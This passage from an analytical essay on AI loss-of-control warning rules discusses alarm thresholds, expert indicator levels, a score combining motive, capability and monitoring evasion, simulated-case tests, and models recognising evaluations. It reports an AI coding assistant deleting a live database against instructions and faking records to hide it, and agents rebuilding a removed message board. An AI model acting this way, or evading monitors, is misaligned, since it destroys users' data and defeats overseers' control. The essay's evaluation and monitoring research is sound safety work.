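If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 0.1%, far below the 15% chance of an event after an alarm. But the chance of an event in a year without an alarm is also about 0.1%, so the action is roughly worthwhile even then. The rule can change a decision only if the threshold for the action falls between 0.1% and 15%. An AI company should keep easy precautions, such as basic monitoring, in place all the time. Very burdensome ones may not be worthwhile even after an alarm.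 The rule is most useful for measures in between, such as delaying a release or restricting what agents can access.

A long run of false alarms can also lead people to ignore the next alarm. Organisations can reduce this danger by publishing the expected share of false alarms in advance, and by starting with a response they can keep repeating. Beutel and colleagues suggest a middle category for estimates too close to the threshold to call, which would prompt further investigation. When they counted only the clear cases in their later data, 33 of 38 alarms were correct, but the model gave no clear answer for more than half of the quarters.

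### Warning levels from experts

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list indicators, the developments that would suggest an attack is coming, and then look for evidence of them. The three authors work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and propose seven indicators that people may be losing control of AI:

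- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training
- gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

The indicators came from four closed-door meetings of experts, follow-up interviews and two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. This method largely avoids the coin-flip problem, because each indicator comes with an explanation of how it could contribute to a loss of control. But experts may share blind spots, or choose behaviours that researchers have already demonstrated and neglect those that nobody has looked for.

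The framework has warning levels from 0 to 5 and gives the indicators no numerical weights. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 includes repeated incidents or two indicators occurring together. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

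Two analysts using these definitions could assign the same event different levels. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case fits level 2 as an isolated incident in real use, but it also fits level 3, because two indicators occurring together are enough. It has three of the four features listed for level 4, and the definition does not make clear whether all four are necessary. The 2026 intrusions are also hard to classify, because they began in controlled tests but reached real companies.

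In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. This is a sensible threshold, but people may not know whether they have crossed it until they try to reverse the situation. For example, OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 removed its agents' message board, but the agents then built another.

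The levels also follow one sequence, in which dangerous behaviour appears in the laboratory, then in a few products, then everywhere. A capable model could skip the middle levels by causing a disaster inside its developer's own systems. The level can also rise when researchers publish more, even if models behave no worse, because several research findings about one indicator are enough for level 2.

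Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level and report no test of how often their levels would miss events or raise false alarms. No one could measure missed catastrophes yet, but several analysts could independently assign levels to the same 50 incidents to test whether the definitions are clear enough to use. Agreement might be poor, since two reviewers agreed only weakly on the severity of incidents in the MIT tracker. Analysts could also assign a level every quarter and check whether more serious incidents follow higher levels.

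### A score from 13 behavioural measures

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, replace verbal levels with a number. They start from theories of crime and human behaviour, which hold that harmful acts require a motive, the ability to carry them out and weak control. The team measured each of these factors in AI models:

| Factor | What the team measured |
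|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, telling users what they want to hear |
| Harm-enabling capability | Acting without supervision, hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats |
| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

The 13 measures come from a mixture of theory, behaviour that researchers have observed in AI models and the dangers named in companies' safety frameworks. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The team averages the measures within each factor and multiplies the three averages:

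score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.12. This score is only a way to rank models, not a 12% chance of losing control.

The weights weren't fitted to data on past failures, so the formula has little room to overfit. But an equally weighted average can hide one dangerous skill. If a model became very good at disabling its monitors and its sabotage score rose from 0.2 to 0.7, its average for evasion would rise by only 0.1, because that factor has five measures. With the numbers above, its overall score would rise only from 0.12 to 0.144.

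To test the score, the team ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. In each case, the model could do something harmful, such as stealing data or shutting down a competing program. The case counted as a failure if the model took the harmful action and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not catch it. The correlation between a model's score and its failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

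The correlation is strong, but it comes from only 13 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. For individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

The simulated cases were also not independent of the score, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario around one measure from each factor, such as power-seeking, autonomy and sabotage. The results therefore show that short tests of certain tendencies can predict how models behave in longer tests of the same tendencies. That could save developers a lot of work, but the results don't show whether either kind of test predicts a real loss of control. GPT-4.1 also judged whether a model had done something harmful, so the monitor and the judge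 may have missed some of the same tricks.

The framework sets no score at which to raise an alarm, so it is not yet a complete warning rule. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which Huang and colleagues describe as too low for a substantial risk of losing control. They cannot calibrate that judgement because no loss of control has been recorded.

### Testing a rule while no catastrophe exists

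Near misses are the obvious substitute for catastrophes when testing a warning rule. Someone could use the 13-measure score to predict which models will gain unauthorised access to outside systems in the coming year, then compare the prediction with what developers disclose. This can expose a bad rule fairly quickly, but passing the test wouldn't fully validate a rule, because near misses and catastrophes may have different causes. A rule might also pass by predicting which companies search their records and publish what they find.

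There are also few near misses to test a rule on. If a rule warned of all the next five, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate would be only 55%. After ten out of ten, it would be 74%. False alarms are easier to study because quiet periods are common. Twenty quiet quarters without an alarm would show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 14% per quarter, provided the quarters are independent.

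Forecasters can learn more from a few events by predicting them in advance than by explaining them afterwards. Suppose four developers are equally likely to have the next serious intrusion, and a rule correctly predicts which one three times in a row. The chance of doing this by luck is 1 in 64, whereas the forecaster with 40 meaningless indicators had a better-than-even chance of sorting ten past quarters perfectly.

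This advantage disappears if many people make predictions and only those who were right publish. If 64 forecasters each tried a worthless rule, we would expect one to be right three times in a row. A public register listing each rule, its date and its author's predictions would let readers count the failures.

Tests on past data are more trustworthy if the forecaster uses only the information available at the time, as the banking team did. A rule for predicting incidents in 2025 should use the database as it stood at the end of 2024, because editors have since added older incidents. The forecaster should also compare the rule with a simple alternative, such as assuming that next quarter will have as many intrusions as the last.

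Alarms can change the outcome they predict. If a company delays a release after an alarm and nothing goes wrong, the alarm may have been false or the delay may have prevented an incident. Re-running the model in an isolated copy of the planned deployment could help show which happened. If it remains unclear, evaluators should record the result as unknown, because counting every such case as a false alarm would make effective rules look less accurate than they are.

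### When developers train against an indicator

A warning indicator is useful only while it tracks the danger it is meant to detect. If developers train a model to score well on the indicator, the score can improve without the danger falling as much. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Huang and colleagues tested this kind of training on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, using examples that addressed its three worst motives: self-preservation, bias in favour of AI and telling users what they want to hear. The failure rate on 400 simulated cases fell from 32% to 25%. These cases were kept separate from the training examples, so the improvement extended beyond what the model had been trained on. Training on all five motives achieved the same reduction but did more damage to the model's general abilities. When the team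 also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at, the failure rate fell to 22%.

This is encouraging for safety, but the score may not remain a good warning sign after training. In an invented example, training halves a model's score, and someone relying on the old relationship might expect the failure rate to halve too, from 32% to 16%. If the rate actually falls only to 25%, the score now understates the danger. To check whether the relationship still holds, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on several models that all received this training.

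Models can also learn to recognise tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. In another experiment, researchers trained models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training, which sometimes made the models better at hiding the behaviour instead of removing it. An indicator could therefore fall because a model has become safer or because it has become better at recognising the test.

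Developers can partly guard against superficial improvements by hiding some indicators from the people who train the model. If the indicators used in training improve and the hidden ones do not, the improvement is probably superficial. The hidden indicators will become less useful over time because developers who see a bad result will want to fix it, so somebody has to keep writing new tests.

### A checklist for a warning rule

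1. Write down the event, the warning period and the action before choosing any indicators. For example, the event could be an AI agent entering an outside company's systems without permission, the period three months, and the action a halt to tests with internet access.

2. Use few indicators, ideally no more than five, and explain how each could lead to the event. "Staff took more than a day to notice an escaped agent" has a clear mechanism, because slow detection gives an agent more time. Keep a list of the indicators that were tried and rejected.

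3. Combine them simply. Equal weights or a plain count are a reasonable start when there are only a few past events, with a separate alarm for any single indicator serious enough to justify action by itself.

4. Set the threshold from the costs of a missed event and a false alarm, before looking at which threshold would have worked best in the past. Change it only when the costs, or the evidence behind the probabilities, change.

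5. Calculate the expected share of false alarms and tell the people who will have to respond. If they would stop responding after five false alarms in a row, choose a cheaper response or a stricter rule.

6. Publish a dated copy of the rule and score it only on later events, alongside a naive rule.

7. Log every alarm, including the false ones, with what people did about it and what happened next. Log the events that came without an alarm in the same place.

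8. Keep at least one indicator out of training, and check regularly whether it still moves with the others.
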